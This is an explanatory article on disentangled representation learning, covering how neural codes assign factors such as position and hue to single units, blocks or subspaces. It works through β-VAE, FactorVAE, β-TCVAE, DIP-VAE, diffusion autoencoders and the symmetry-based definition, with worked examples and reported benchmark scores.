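# Disentangled representation learning and how groups of neurons encode concepts

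## What factors of variation, concepts and neural codes are

Disentangled representation learning aims to train a neural network to store the separate causes of variation in its data, such as an object's position and colour, in separate parts of its internal code. Researchers hope that such codes will be easier to interpret, control and reuse for new tasks. They disagree about whether a "part" is a single artificial neuron, a set of neurons, or a direction across many neurons.

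### Units, codes and factors

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for a given input. The activations of a layer form a vector with one coordinate per unit. This vector is the layer's code for the input, also called its representation.

Calling the vector a representation can be a weak claim. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a loose sense in which any internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so a heart rate represents excitement. A stronger condition is that the information is in a usable format, which researchers often take to mean that a weighted sum of the units can read it out. Signals leaving the retina carry information about an object's identity, but the brain has to process them further before a weighted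 sum can read it out. Disentanglement concerns this format, which can differ between two codes that carry the same information.

A factor of variation is a property that varies across the data and helps to explain it. Shapes3D, a standard set of computer-drawn scenes, has six: the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle. A simpler example is a set of pictures of one disc on a black background. The disc has a position p along a horizontal line and a hue h, an angle on the colour wheel between 0 and 360 degrees. Each picture may contain thousands of pixels, but p and h determine all of them. Unobserved numbers like these are called latent variables when a model assumes that they underlie its data.

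A concept is a factor that a person can name, such as "hue", or a nameable value of a factor, such as "red", though usage varies. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) notes that many researchers define concepts as statistically independent factors, but objects that concepts with distinct meanings can depend on each other. For example, a fruit's colour depends on its ripeness. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as latent variables underlying a trained network's activations, whereas the older literature looked for the latent variables underlying images.

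Many methods for learning codes build on a network called an autoencoder. Its encoder f turns an input x into a code f(x), and its decoder g turns the code into a reconstruction of the input, g(f(x)). Training adjusts both to minimise the total of L(x, g(f(x))) over the training examples, where L measures the difference between input and reconstruction, often as a squared difference. The network also needs a constraint to keep it from simply copying its input, such as a code with fewer units than the input or a penalty on the activations.

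Training for reconstruction alone only weakly constrains how the code is arranged. When the encoder and decoder are both linear and L is the squared error, the autoencoder finds the same subspace as principal components analysis, a classical method that finds the directions of greatest variance. It need not find the same axes within that subspace.

### What Bengio, Courville and Vincent proposed

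The usual reference for the goal of disentangling is a survey by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), *Representation Learning*, which appeared in a journal in 2013. They start from priors, meaning general assumptions about the world that hold across many tasks, and four of these bear on disentangling:

- Several factors generate the data, and most of what a learner finds out about one factor holds for many settings of the others. A network that can locate a red disc should not have to start again with a blue one.
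- Only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. This is sparsity, and a code can reflect it by keeping most units at zero.
- Successive observations tend to share the same categories or to differ by small steps, and different factors change at different speeds. The speed of change can therefore help to tell factors apart.
- At a high level, factors relate to one another in simple ways, typically linear ones.

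Bengio and colleagues present these priors as aids to discovering and disentangling the factors. They say it is an open question how to turn this goal into a training objective.

They also want codes to be distributed, an idea from the 1980s. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrast a distributed code with a local one, which uses one computing element for each entity. In the same year, Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, described concepts as patterns of activity over many neurons. The neurons in a distributed code can still be interpretable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit Hinton's paper with showing that networks can learn such patterns, and add that the neurons encoded interpretable properties of the concepts.

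The argument for distributed codes is that they can distinguish many more regions of the input space than one-hot codes with the same number of units. In a one-hot code exactly one unit is active at a time, so N units can distinguish N regions. A distributed code can distinguish up to about 2^k regions, where k is the number of active units, which equals N in a dense code. In both cases the number of parameters grows in proportion to N. With twenty units, a one-hot code can distinguish 20 cases, while a code whose units can each be on or off can distinguish 1,048,576. The gain comes from reusing each parameter for many inputs that are not close neighbours of one another.

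Suppose the disc's position and hue each take 100 values. A local code needs 10,000 units, one for every combination. A code with separate units for position and hue needs 200, 100 for each, and two are active for any picture. The number of possible patterns limits how many pictures a code can distinguish. Training may not reach that limit, and the patterns it produces may not correspond to anything a person would call a factor.

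Disentangling also differs from invariance, and Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the code keeps information. An invariant code for hue gives the same output wherever the disc sits, so position is lost, whereas a disentangled code also keeps position, in a different part of the code. Many image networks build invariance by pooling, which replaces the outputs of neighbouring detectors with their maximum or sum. The pooled values can indicate that an edge is present but not exactly where it is, and they are not enough on their own to rebuild the picture accurately.

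That loss is harmless if the task never needs the missing detail, but designers seldom know this in advance, and one code may have to serve several tasks. In a video of people, one task may need a person's identity, another the action, and another the pose relative to the camera. This is why the advice is to disentangle as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical. Parts of the code should still be invariant to some factors. The part that represents hue, for example, should not change with position, though the code as a whole should retain both.

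### Groups of numbers in the same survey

Many later accounts credit the survey with a stricter goal. In *Disentangled Representation Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) attribute to it a definition in which single latent variables respond to single factors. MIT's current teaching notes, *Representation Learning*, summarise the survey's goal as having different dimensions capture independent factors.

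The survey's own text is looser and allows a factor to have several units, so this idea is as old as the research programme itself. In discussing data that change over time, Bengio and colleagues write that some factors "should really be represented by a group of numbers", such as the x, y and z position of an object. They expect that such numbers tend to change together. In discussing disentangling algorithms, they also describe features organised in groups, each with a detector for a pattern and several numbers for the pattern's pose. They take this arrangement from the transforming autoencoder of Hinton and colleagues (2011).

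A footnote on distributed codes describes a different arrangement, in which each concept activates k features (units of the code) and each feature helps to represent many concepts. If every unit serves many concepts, how can the factors be separate?

Whether a code can meet both demands depends on what counts as a concept. If a concept is a whole picture, such as "red disc on the left", the 200-unit code meets both, because the unit for red helps to represent 100 different pictures and still responds only to hue. But if the concept is "red" itself, spread over several units that also help to represent particular positions, then individual units mix the factors. The footnote is compatible with both readings, and much of the later disagreement is between them.

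### One disc, four codes

The disc shows how the alternatives differ. All four codes below keep both p and h.

**Code 1** uses one unit for each factor, giving (p, h). It is the easiest to read, but it puts hue, which is circular, on a number line. As the disc's hue passes through red, the second unit drops from almost 360 to 0 even though the picture hardly changes.

Whatever scale is used, a single unit's activation must either jump somewhere on the colour wheel or take the same value for two different hues. Suppose the activation u(h) varies continuously with hue, and let d(h) = u(h) − u(h + 180°) be the difference between the activations for opposite hues. Rotating h by 180° reverses the sign of d, so d must be zero for some hue. That hue and its opposite produce the same activation.

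Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018) argue in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* that the jump makes training targets harder for a network to fit, because it breaks a smooth set of training examples into a disconnected set of targets. They tested rotations in three dimensions, for which a continuous code needs at least five numbers. In an autoencoder test, the discontinuous codes had mean errors up to 6 to 14 times higher than the continuous ones.

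Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, found a related failure with hue when they trained a β-VAE, an autoencoder with an added penalty that favours independent units, on pictures of an object that varied in hue and size. Varying its hue unit across its range covered only an arc of the colour wheel, and which arc depended on the starting picture. The best single unit removed 67% of the uncertainty about hue, compared with 89% for the best coordinate of their own method, FactoMap. The comparison is uneven because FactoMap is given the circular shape of hue in advance. On size, FactoMap did worse than the β-VAE (78% against 87%).

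**Code 2** keeps one unit for position but uses two for hue: (p, cos h, sin h). As the hue goes round the colour wheel, the pair moves round a circle and returns to its starting point without a jump. Neither unit of the pair can identify the hue alone. For example, cos h is the same at 90 and 270 degrees. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) uses the same encoding to predict an image's rotation angle, and recovers the angle from the two outputs with the two-argument arctangent.

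**Code 3** rotates code 2, so that its three units a, b and c hold weighted sums:

- a = (2p − cos h + 2 sin h) / 3
- b = (2p + 2 cos h − sin h) / 3
- c = (−p + 2 cos h + 2 sin h) / 3

Every unit now responds to both factors, so the code looks mixed to anyone who inspects the units one at a time. But the weighted sum (2a + 2b − c) / 3 equals p for every hue. Moving the disc shifts the code along a fixed line, and changing its hue moves the code around a circle in a plane perpendicular to that line.

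**Code 4** mixes the factors nonlinearly. It stores (q, cos(h + q), sin(h + q)), where q = p + cos² h and angles are in radians. Both factors can be recovered, since the cosine and sine give h + q, subtracting q gives h, and subtracting cos² h from q gives p. But no weighted sum of these units tracks one factor and ignores the other. In the terms of Baker and colleagues, both factors are present in a format that a linear readout cannot use.

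| Code | What the units hold | Units that respond to hue | What belongs to each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, h | one, with a jump | a unit |
| 2 | p, cos h, sin h | two | a unit for p, a block of two for hue |
| 3 | weighted sums of code 2 | all three | a subspace |
| 4 | a nonlinear mixture | all three | no unit, block or subspace |

A block is a set of whole units assigned to a factor. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a formal version in which each factor is assigned to exactly one component of the code, and each component depends only on the factors assigned to it. A component may hold several factors and may have several dimensions. A subspace is a more general set of directions in the space of activations, such as a line or a plane, and need not line up with any units. Code 2 has both blocks and subspaces, while code 3 has only subspaces. A code is axis-aligned if its factors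 lie along individual units.

The word "feature" blurs these distinctions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use it for single neurons, directions in activation space and components of a network's circuits. A claim that a network "has a feature for hue" could describe code 2 or code 3, depending on who makes it.

### Three meanings of "group"

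In their survey, Bengio and colleagues use "group" to mean a set of units. "Block" is a safer word because the literature uses "group" in two other senses.

The mathematical sense comes from Higgins, Amos and colleagues' *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Here, a group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all the rotations of the colour wheel. Their example is a grid world much like the disc, with one object that changes position and hue. When the object leaves the grid on one side, it re-enters on the other, so every move is always possible. They call a code disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which changes under one set of transformations and stays fixed under the rest.

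Their definition prescribes neither the number of dimensions in a subspace nor its axes, so rotating a code, as code 3 rotates code 2, does not make it less disentangled. The definition also rules out some splits that look natural. Rotations in three dimensions, for example, do not divide into three independent factors and have to share one subspace, because turning an object about one axis and then another gives a different result from the same turns in reverse order.

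A group can also be a set of examples. *Multi-Level Variational Autoencoder* (Bouchacourt, Tomioka and Nowozin, 2017) sorts training data into groups whose members share a value of one factor. Pictures of circles and stars in green, yellow and blue might form one group of circles and one of stars. For the disc, a group would be a set of pictures with the same hue and different positions. The model receives the groups without labels for the shared factor or its value. It then encodes the shared factor in one group of units and the remaining variation in another.

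### The competing views

Whether a factor should have one dimension or several was, Higgins and colleagues wrote in 2018, "definitely a point of disagreement".

On the first view, each factor should have its own unit. Gupta and colleagues describe the aim as a code in which changing one factor of the world changes only one coordinate. On the second view, each factor has its own block of units. Wang and colleagues call this "vector-wise" and consider it better suited to complex factors in real scenes, such as a person's identity. On the third view, which Squires and Ravikumar set out for large trained networks, single units typically respond to many concepts, sometimes because the network represents more concepts than it has units (superposition). A second model afterwards extracts the concepts from this shared code.

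## The view that each factor should have its own unit

The argument for giving each factor its own unit is that the code is easier to interpret and use. If one unit of the disc's code holds only position, a person can find out what it means by changing its value and watching the decoder's pictures, without first working out which units belong together or which weighted sum to read. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, add that people can drop the unit for a task that should ignore position, select the units a new task needs, and set a unit to a chosen value to observe the effects. Their wording lets a factor occupy several units, which would preserve most of these benefits. A single unit is simpler because there is only one number to read and set.

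The other main argument is that separate units help a network handle new combinations of factors. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016) argue in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* that a network that knows size and shape separately can handle a small square even if every small shape in its training data was a heart or an oval. They based their training method's constraints on theories of the visual brain, and later work compared the resulting units with single neurons in macaques.

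Some researchers define disentanglement as each factor having its own unit. In *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) consider a code fully disentangled only if no factor affects more than one unit. Kim and Mnih (2018) adopt a similar definition in *Disentangling by Factorising* but call it simplistic because it doesn't allow for factors that depend on one another or form hierarchies. They therefore think it suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

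When images have no labels for factors such as position or hue, a training objective cannot directly measure whether a unit encodes one of them. Since at least 1992, researchers have used the statistical independence of units, which an objective can measure, as a substitute. That year, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed learning factorial codes, in which the probability of a whole code is the product of the probabilities of its units' values. As Kim and Mnih describe it, his method penalises an autoencoder when one unit's value can be predicted from the others.

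### The variational autoencoder and its price list

The best-known methods of this kind build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds noise to its code. For each picture x, it works as follows:

1. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every unit of the code. Papers on VAEs call these units latents.
2. The program draws a random number ε from a standard normal distribution for each latent, and sets the latent's value to z = μ + σε.
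3. The decoder turns these values into a reconstruction.
4. Training adjusts both networks to raise the average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) || p(z)).

Here p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original picture, so the first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The distribution q(z|x) describes the noisy codes that the encoder produces for x. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution, usually one in which the latents are independent standard normals. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q(z|x) is from the prior and equals zero only when the two are identical.

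Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, compare each latent to a noisy communication channel. The KL term puts an upper bound on the information that the channels carry per picture, and training charges for it. For one latent the charge is

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Suppose a latent stores the disc's position, and for one picture its mean is 1 and its standard deviation 0.5. The charge is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) = 0.818 nats. A latent that ignores the picture, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 every time, costs nothing. Precision is expensive: once σ is small, halving it adds about 0.69 nats, or one bit.

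The β-VAE multiplies this KL penalty by a number β, usually greater than 1, so its objective is the reconstruction term minus β × KL(q(z|x) || p(z)). At β = 4, the penalty for the latent in the example is 3.27 nats, and using the latent raises the objective only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than that.

Burgess and colleagues showed the effect of β using pictures of a blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. An ordinary VAE (β = 1) spread the two factors over four latents, and small changes to a latent sometimes made the spot jump or produced two spots. With β = 150, the model used two latents and the spot moved smoothly. They argue that a high β makes the noisy codes of different pictures overlap, so the decoder sometimes reconstructs the wrong picture. These errors are smallest when pictures with neighbouring codes look alike.

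The first large demonstration used a dataset now called dSprites, which contains 737,280 drawings of hearts, ovals and squares that vary in size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Higgins and colleagues trained a model with β = 4 and ten latents, five of which came to carry information. Horizontal position, vertical position and size had one latent each. Rotation had two, which behaved roughly like the cosine and sine of the angle. This early success of the one-unit view therefore used two units for one factor, arranged like those for hue in code 2.

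To test recombination, they removed some combinations from training, including all small squares, which left about 55% of the drawings. A simple classifier could still identify from the code which factor had changed in the missing combinations. It did much worse with a model trained at β = 0, but that is a weak baseline because β = 0 removes the penalty entirely. They also gave both encoders drawings of mushrooms, rectangles and triangles, which were not in the training data. They then used a linear map to match the codes to a decoder trained on the new shapes. The average reconstruction error was 0.42 for β = 4 and 0.93 for β = 0.

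A further experiment gave such a model pictures of a figure with four arms. The arms varied in length in pairs, with one hidden number for each pair. The model used one latent for each pair and a third to switch between two halves of one pair's range of lengths. Its factors therefore followed the statistics of the data rather than the visible parts of the figure.

### Why β-VAE pictures blur

The usual objection to the β-VAE is that its reconstructions are blurry. Higgins and colleagues, who designed it, reported from the start that well-disentangled codes often produced blurred pictures, while entangled codes often produced the sharpest ones. Raising β also improved disentanglement only up to a point, above which the latents carried too little information and the factors became entangled again.

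The cause lies in what the KL charge contains. Chen and colleagues averaged it over the whole data set and split it into three parts:

average KL(q(z|x) || p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) || ∏ q(zⱼ)) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) || p(zⱼ))

In this formula q(z) is the distribution of codes over all the data, and q(zⱼ) is the distribution of latent j alone.

- **Mutual information**, I(x; z), measures how much the code reveals about which picture produced it.
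- **Total correlation**, the middle term, measures how strongly the latents depend on one another. Take two latents that are each 0 half the time and 1 half the time. If they always agree, their total correlation is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If they are independent, it is zero.
- **Per-dimension KL**, the last term, measures how far each latent's overall distribution lies from the standard normal.

A β-VAE penalizes all three parts of the KL term more heavily, but only the total correlation measures dependence between latents. The extra penalty on mutual information makes the encoder discard detail that the decoder cannot restore. If this explanation is right, blur is a side effect of penalizing the wrong quantity, and several models from 2017 and 2018 changed the penalty accordingly. In the table, R is the reconstruction term, K is the whole KL penalty, and T is the total correlation.

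| Model | Training maximises | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | R − K | accurate reconstruction from a noisy code |
| β-VAE | R − βK | a tighter limit on all information |
| FactorVAE | R − K − γT | independence, without an extra charge on detail |
| β-TCVAE | R − K − (β − 1)T | the same |
| DIP-VAE | R − K − a penalty on covariances | uncorrelated latents |
| AnnealedVAE | R − γ\|K − C\|, with C rising | a limit that loosens during training |

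### Charging for dependence alone

FactorVAE, by Kim and Mnih, and β-TCVAE, by Chen and colleagues, have the same objective. *Variational Mutual Information Maximization Framework for VAE Latent Codes* (2020) shows that they match exactly when γ = β − 1. The two methods differ in how they estimate the total correlation, which depends on the codes of the entire data set and is too slow to compute exactly at every training step.

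FactorVAE estimates the total correlation with a second network, a discriminator. The program takes a batch of codes and shuffles the values of each latent separately across the batch, which puts the position value from one picture beside the hue value from another. Each latent keeps its own distribution, but any dependence between latents disappears. The discriminator learns to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, and the odds it assigns give the estimate. If it cannot distinguish them, the latents are close to independent. Kim and Mnih found that the discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, although the true value still fell during training. β-TCVAE instead estimates the total correlation from each batch with a weighted formula, which is simpler but biased.

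Kim and Mnih compared FactorVAE with the β-VAE on dSprites, using their own measure of disentanglement. Averaged over ten runs, FactorVAE scored about 0.82 and the β-VAE about 0.73, at nearly the same reconstruction error. On Shapes3D, the models' best average scores were similar, but FactorVAE had the lower reconstruction error (3,515 against 3,570). Neither model reliably captured the shape of the dSprites objects. Shape is a category, so a latent with normally distributed noise is poorly suited to representing it.

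Chen and colleagues reported that β-TCVAE had the highest median score on their metric, the mutual information gap (MIG), though many individual runs scored poorly. On pictures of chairs, it learned two properties that the β-VAE missed: the chair's material and the leg rotation of swivel chairs. They attribute this to the model's lighter penalty on mutual information, since both properties are subtle. But removing that penalty hardly changed the results, so most of the benefit seems to come from the weight on total correlation.

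Low total correlation does not guarantee a useful code. As Kim and Mnih point out, an encoder that ignores its input and outputs pure noise has a total correlation of zero. So does a code in which only one latent is active, even if that latent mixes every factor. Total correlation is a useful measure only when the code also retains enough information for good reconstructions.

Kumar and colleagues' DIP-VAE replaces total correlation with a quantity that is easier to compute. It penalises the covariance between each pair of latents and pulls each latent's variance towards 1. One version applies this to the encoder's means and another to the noisy samples. The first version keeps every latent active, which can split a factor across several latents when there are more latents than factors, so Kumar and colleagues recommend the second in that case. They reported that DIP-VAE produced images about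 as good as an ordinary VAE's and much better than a β-VAE's.

Zero covariance is a weaker condition than independence, as circular factors show. If all hues are equally common, cos h and sin h have zero covariance, but knowing one determines the other up to its sign. The two hue units in code 2 therefore incur no covariance penalty in DIP-VAE, but they would incur a total correlation penalty. That penalty favours a single hue unit, even though such a unit must either jump at some hue or give different hues the same value.

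### A growing limit, and an adversarial route

Burgess and colleagues still penalized the whole KL term but changed its target. Their model, often called AnnealedVAE, penalizes any gap between the KL term and a capacity C. For dSprites, C rises from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps. This gradual increase is meant to make factors enter the code one after another, each in a new latent, while the earlier latents keep their roles.

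A simplified model that received the true factors as input transmitted them in the expected order. Below 5 nats it transmitted only position, because a shape drawn a few pixels out of place matches the original badly. Size began to appear at about 6 nats. Shape was recognisable at 15.4 nats and rotation at 23.8, by which point the pictures were sharp.

The full model, trained on coloured versions of the same drawings, separated position, size, shape and rotation, and used three more latents for colour. Its reconstructions were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Burgess and colleagues presented visual evidence for this and did not report a disentanglement score. The evidence is enough to show that an axis-aligned code does not have to produce blurred pictures, at least on simple drawings.

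InfoGAN, from 2016, builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. InfoGAN reserves a few of the random numbers and rewards mutual information between them and the generated picture, so each reserved number must have a visible effect. The β-VAE instead penalizes information, although the two quantities are not identical, because InfoGAN measures the information in pictures that it generates itself.

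InfoGAN handles categories such as shape more easily than VAEs do. Kim and Mnih tested a more stable version of it on dSprites and gave it four continuous variables and one categorical variable with three values. The model learned only size, and it encoded information about position in the categorical variable. Its scores stayed low after extensive tuning, but Kim and Mnih thought the network architecture might be part of the reason.

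### Why latents line up with factors at all

A VAE's latents could each mix position and size and still be as independent and informative as latents that encode one factor each. The basic objective seems to favor neither arrangement. Its prior is an isotropic Gaussian, which rotation leaves unchanged, so if every code is rotated and the decoder undoes the rotation, the reconstruction and KL terms stay the same. In practice, though, VAEs often learn latents that align with individual factors.

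Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced the preference to a restriction on the encoder. The encoder outputs one standard deviation per latent and no correlations, so its covariance matrix is diagonal. The noisy codes for a picture therefore form an elliptical cloud whose axes are parallel to the latent axes. The encoder can stretch this ellipse but cannot tilt it, which breaks the rotational symmetry. Rolínek and colleagues suppose that designers chose the restriction to make computation easier, hence the "accident" in the title.

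Their worked example has a decoder that turns two latents, x and y, into the outputs 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the latents causes an average squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², because x affects the outputs far more than y does. The KL penalty limits the total precision, which amounts to fixing the product of σₓ and σᵧ. When that product is 1, the lowest possible error is 24.5, which requires little noise in x and a lot in y.

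Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both latents affect the outputs about equally, and the error becomes 30.5σₓ² + 22.5σᵧ². Giving one latent more precision than the other now helps little, so the lowest possible error is 52.4, more than twice the original code's 24.5. The ideal rotation makes the effects of the two latents on the output perpendicular. The original code is already close to that rotation, and adjusting it to match would only lower the error to 23.2.

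Rolínek and colleagues prove a version of this for nonlinear decoders. Near each picture, the noise pushes the effects of the active latents towards perpendicular directions, much as principal components analysis would choose them. When they let the encoder output a full covariance matrix rather than a diagonal one, the average disentanglement score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. Runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for the β-VAE. But the ordering was the same on a synthetic data set with two linear factors (0.99 against 0.71).

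The mechanism finds directions that differ in how much they change the pixels, which need not be factors that a person would name. When two factors change the picture equally, it does not favor any particular rotation of the pair. Horizontal and vertical position on dSprites are nearly such a case, since Burgess and colleagues found that the two received equal shares of the capacity. Higgins and colleagues nevertheless found that the position latents matched the horizontal and vertical axes, so this local argument may not be the full explanation.

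FactorVAE and β-TCVAE favour particular axes for a second reason. Rotating a code does not change the sum of its total correlation and its per-dimension KL, because that sum is the KL divergence from q(z) to a rotationally symmetric prior. The β-VAE weights both parts equally, so a rotation that lowers one raises the other by the same amount. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE put extra weight on total correlation alone, which favours rotations that make the latents independent. The extra weight favours no particular rotation if the factors are independent normal variables with equal variance, because they stay independent under every rotation.

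### VAE frameworks since 2025

The scores above come from a few data sets, most of them computer-generated. They also predate a comparison of about 12,000 trained models, which found that random seeds and settings could matter more than the choice of method. Recent work uses the older models as components or baselines.

*Disentangling Granularity* (2025) starts from β-TCVAE and repeatedly breaks its total correlation down further. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of latents. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) presents the bfVAE, which combines AnnealedVAE's capacity target with FactorVAE's penalty. With particular weights, the bfVAE reduces to the β-VAE, FactorVAE or the plain VAE.

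Lang and colleagues argue that a high β suits images, whose neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, but discards real signal from a table of measurements with a few dozen columns. The table below gives their separation index, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when different latents affect different input features. Reconstruction error is in brackets.

| Data | bfVAE | FactorVAE | β-VAE | plain VAE |
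|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic table, 15 columns | 0.891 (0.75) | 0.807 (2.13) | 0.366 (0.64) | 0.544 (2.18) |
| Synthetic table, 100 columns | 0.913 (0.39) | 0.940 (1.28) | 0.252 (0.56) | 0.866 (1.35) |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.184 (3.10) | 0.089 (3.46) | 0.053 (5.11) | 0.078 (3.28) |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.116 (11.07) | 0.052 (10.36) | 0 (19.58) | 0.029 (10.16) |

The combined model usually separates the factors well without losing much detail. On the 100-column table, FactorVAE separates them slightly better but has more than three times the reconstruction error. On faces, the β-VAE kept only one informative latent and produced by far the worst reconstructions, so the old objection still holds when β is badly matched.

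These numbers support only limited conclusions, for two reasons. Lang and colleagues designed the index themselves, and it rewards latents that affect separate features, an arrangement that is rare in real images. Also, Kim and Mnih's older score hardly distinguishes the models on the 100-column table, except for the β-VAE, which scores 0.77. bfVAE, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE all score 1.00, and the plain VAE scores 0.99.

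### Diffusion autoencoders

Other researchers have replaced the decoder with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and generates a new image by starting from noise and removing it in many steps. A diffusion autoencoder adds an encoder whose code guides this denoising. Because the diffusion model is good at producing fine detail, the code can mainly represent the main factors and stay compact without blurring the image.

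EncDiff, a simple model of this type, turns each scalar unit of the code into a vector, or token. The decoder receives the tokens through cross-attention, which lets each region of the image draw on some tokens more than others. EncDiff adds no penalty for dependence between units.

In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion autoencoder on Shapes3D 25 times, changing only the random seed. The runs ended with similar image quality but very different disentanglement. Some runs improved image quality quickly but separated the factors poorly, while others improved more slowly in both image quality and disentanglement. The two kinds of run diverged early in training.

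One suspected cause is the skip connections in the decoder, which carry detail from its early layers directly to its late ones. They let the network produce good pictures without organising the code. When Rasal and colleagues switched these connections off, disentanglement rose but reconstruction became much worse, so the conflict between detail and separation had only moved to another part of the network.

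Their own model, SteeringDRL, keeps the connections behind adjustable gates that start almost closed. Its training starts with lightly noised images and gradually adds heavily noised ones. The next table compares DCI disentanglement scores, which range from 0 to 1. Only EncDiff and SteeringDRL were run under matched conditions, with 20 tokens and ten seeds each. The other rows repeat published figures.

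| Model | Shapes3D | Cars3D | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff | 0.723 | 0.232 | 0.337 |
| FDAE | 0.917 | 0.232 | not reported |
| DyGA | 0.938 | 0.414 | 0.627 |
| EncDiff | 0.916 | 0.258 | 0.670 |
| SteeringDRL | 0.954 | 0.624 | 0.690 |

The large gain is on Cars3D, a dataset of rendered cars. On MPI3D-toy, which contains computer renderings of a robot arm, the difference is no larger than the variation between random seeds. With ten tokens, EncDiff scored slightly higher there (0.627 against 0.602).

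In a step-by-step comparison on Shapes3D with ten tokens, EncDiff alone scored 0.828. Weighting noise levels differently in the training loss raised this to 0.932, about the same as the complete SteeringDRL's 0.926. The other changes made results more consistent between seeds, reducing the standard deviation, averaged over three scores, from 0.078 to 0.039. One of those scores, MIG, also drops when a second unit carries information about the same factor. The complete model's MIG was only 0.353 out of 1, as one would expect if several units still shared a factor.

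## The view that each factor should have its own group of units

Some factors, such as hue and rotation in three dimensions, cannot be represented by one number without jumps or ambiguity. Even the β-VAE used two latents for the rotation of the dSprites shapes. The alternative is to give each factor its own block of units, as code 2 does with one unit for position and two for hue. Moving the disc should not change the hue units, and changing its hue should not change the position unit, but neither hue unit has to mean anything on its own.

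A person's identity is even harder to represent with one number because it has no natural order or scale, and the same is true of a car's type. Cars3D contains 183 cars, each seen from 24 horizontal angles and 4 elevations. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) measured where BYOL, a network that learns to give similar codes to altered copies of the same picture, stores these factors. Information about car type and horizontal angle was spread over many units, which the study attributes to the difficulty of representing either factor in a few dimensions. BYOL's training does not reward a compact code, so the result does not prove that one is impossible.

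In their survey, Wang and colleagues contrast "vector-wise" methods, which give each factor a block of numbers, with "dimension-wise" methods, which give each factor one number and appear mostly in work on simple synthetic data. How many numbers a factor needs depends on the scene. Size may need one number in a set of drawings, but in a realistic scene it may split into width and height. A block can therefore hold one factor that needs several numbers, or several smaller factors treated as one.

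### A definition from symmetry

The 2018 definition by Higgins and colleagues starts from changes to the world instead of a list of factors. Let W be the set of possible states of the world and G a group of transformations of those states. For the disc, G contains every shift in position, every rotation of the hue and every combination of the two. (This assumes for now that the line has no ends, so every shift is possible.) G is the direct product G₁ × G₂ of the group of shifts and the group of hue rotations, because each transformation consists of one shift and one hue rotation, and neither affects the other.

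Let f(w) be the code that the encoder produces for a picture of state w. The code is disentangled with respect to this split of G if three conditions hold:

1. Every transformation g of the world has a counterpart that acts on codes.
2. g · f(w) = f(g · w). Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the counterpart.
3. The space of codes splits into subspaces, Z = Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, so that G₁ changes only the part of the code in Z₁ and G₂ only the part in Z₂.

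The symbol ⊕ means that every code can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one vector from each subspace. Each additional factor adds a subgroup and a subspace.

Code 2 meets all three conditions. A shift by s and a hue rotation by α together map (p, cos h, sin h) to (p + s, cos(h + α), sin(h + α)). The position subspace is the first axis, and the hue subspace is the plane spanned by the other two.

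Code 3 also meets these conditions. Each of its units responds to both factors, so someone who wants one unit per factor would reject it. Its position subspace is the line through (2, 2, −1), and its hue subspace is the plane perpendicular to that line. Code 4 does not meet the conditions, because no weighted sum of its units varies with hue but not with position.

A stricter, linear version of the definition requires every transformation to act on the code as a matrix. The hue rotation in code 2 meets this requirement, since it changes cos h to cos α cos h − sin α sin h and sin h to sin α cos h + cos α sin h. The shift doesn't, because it moves zero, which a matrix always leaves in place. The grid world of Higgins and colleagues avoids this problem because its opposite edges connect, which makes position circular too. The code stores horizontal position, vertical position and colour each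 as a point on its own circle, which takes six real numbers in total.

In the linear version, a factor can need more than one unit. Suppose a single real number stores one of N hues, and each step round the colour wheel multiplies it by k. After N steps the hue is back where it started, so kᴺ must equal 1, and the only real solutions are 1 and −1. One number can therefore distinguish at most two hues in this way, while a pair of numbers can distinguish any number of them.

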